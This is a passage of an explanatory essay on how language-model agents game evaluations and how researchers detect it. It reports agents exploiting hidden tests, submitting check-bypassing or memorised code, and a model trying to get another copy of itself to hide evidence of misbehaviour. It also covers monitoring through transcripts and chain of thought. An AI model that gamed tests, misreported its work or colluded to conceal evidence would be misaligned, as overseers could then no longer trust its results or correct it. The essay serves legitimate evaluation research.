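Language-model agents now take on long programming tasks, where they can often inspect and alter much of their test environment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR published three such estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all based on the same runs (METR, 2026).

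| How METR counted runs with cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| As successes | over 270 | not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

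Each way of counting the runs in which the model cheated has a problem. Counting them as failures probably underestimates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and there were few of these to begin with. METR (2026) had expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, of which 31 take people at least eight hours, and The Decoder reports that only five take 16 hours or more.

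METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still judges that the model is not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI provided. Using this outside evidence is sensible, but the benchmark results come from the company whose model METR was testing.

### Flawed checks and actual cheating

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how easily an agent could cheat if it tried. They built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to find and exploit weaknesses in a benchmark, using only the information and actions available to a model in a normal test. In ten popular agent benchmarks for programming, web browsing and other computer work, BenchJack found 219 flaws. It achieved near-perfect results on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

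These results show that the checks are weak enough to make the benchmarks hackable, in Skalse and colleagues' terms, but not that existing leaderboard results are fraudulent. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation report searching the center's records for successes that were due to cheating. The share was between 0.1% and 0.3% for each type of cheating they found on two public benchmarks, and 4.8% on an internal cybersecurity benchmark. They describe these figures as lower bounds.

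Rates of attempted metric gaming can be much higher on long tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and agent software on 20 programming projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. In 13.8% of 1,300 runs, the agent took at least one action that looked like an attempt to exploit the test. In 10.2%, it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the checks. Among the models with the most runs, the rate of such submissions ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26.0% for GPT-5.5.

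None of the 132 bypasses earned any reward, which Desai and colleagues credit to several layers of defence. But an exploit that left no trace and fooled the checks would look like an honest success in their data, and they acknowledge they haven't measured how many exploits their audit misses. Their result is good evidence that the defences stop recognisable cheating, but it can't establish that no cheating succeeded.

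### A second metric

Comparing the optimised metric with one that nobody optimised is a simple way to look for gaming. In the Oracle task, checking the agent's depth would have revealed the problem at once, because an agent on the first level cannot have met a character who lives below the fifth.

The second metric must depend on different evidence from the first. If a faulty check recorded an unlock that never happened, Crafter's return and score would both rise, so comparing them could not expose the error.

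*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to programming. Each of its 30 tasks has visible tests, which check features one at a time, and hidden tests, which check the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might check one type of query, and a hidden test might combine three. *SpecBench* defines the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

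Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests differed greatly. In the most extreme example, an agent clearly gamed the tests by producing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But the gap was larger for weaker models and larger programs, as one would also expect if agents were honestly trying and failing to make the parts work together. The difference between the two scores therefore can't establish reward hacking by itself, even though it is called the "reward hacking gap".

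Evidence that selection widens the gap is mixed. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of searching for a good program, including one that always keeps the candidate with the best visible result. That method produced the largest gap with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, but with another agent, OpenCode, a method that explores several branches did.

A second metric also loses its value if researchers use it to choose agents. If they kept whichever version had the smallest gap, they would indirectly be optimising for the hidden tests too.

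### Reading what the agent did

Klissarov and colleagues discovered the hallucination trick by examining the agent's behaviour; the success rate alone would not have revealed it. Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators routinely review transcripts, using AI tools to help cover large numbers of them. Desai and colleagues used a language model this way to rate how suspicious each run was.

This works only for cheating that leaves a trace. Wang and colleagues add that reviewing every run is expensive, that automated detectors are unreliable, and that a review finds a problem only after an agent has exploited it. They prefer to repair benchmarks in advance. They alternated between finding flaws and fixing them, which reduced the share of tasks BenchJack could exploit from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks, and to zero on two of those. BenchJack found no more exploits on those two,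 but a different or stronger attacker might still find one.

Transcripts also become less informative if developers train models to keep suspicious reasoning out of them. Penalising such reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. METR praises OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the problems were easy to see, and says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of them.

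### Held-out tasks

Unseen tasks, such as Crafter's new maps, protect against an agent memorising answers, but they don't stop it from exploiting a faulty check that all the tasks share. The hallucination trick worked even though every NetHack dungeon is new.

Desai and colleagues note that hiding the tests also creates a problem, because agents that get no feedback during a long project need unrealistically detailed instructions. They therefore give agents visible tests for most tasks and keep stricter ones for the final result.

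Held-out tasks can become a target even if no agent sees them. When researchers run several versions of an agent on the same held-out tasks and keep the best, they select partly for luck, just as they would by picking the highest Crafter score. They then need new tasks to measure how good the chosen version is.
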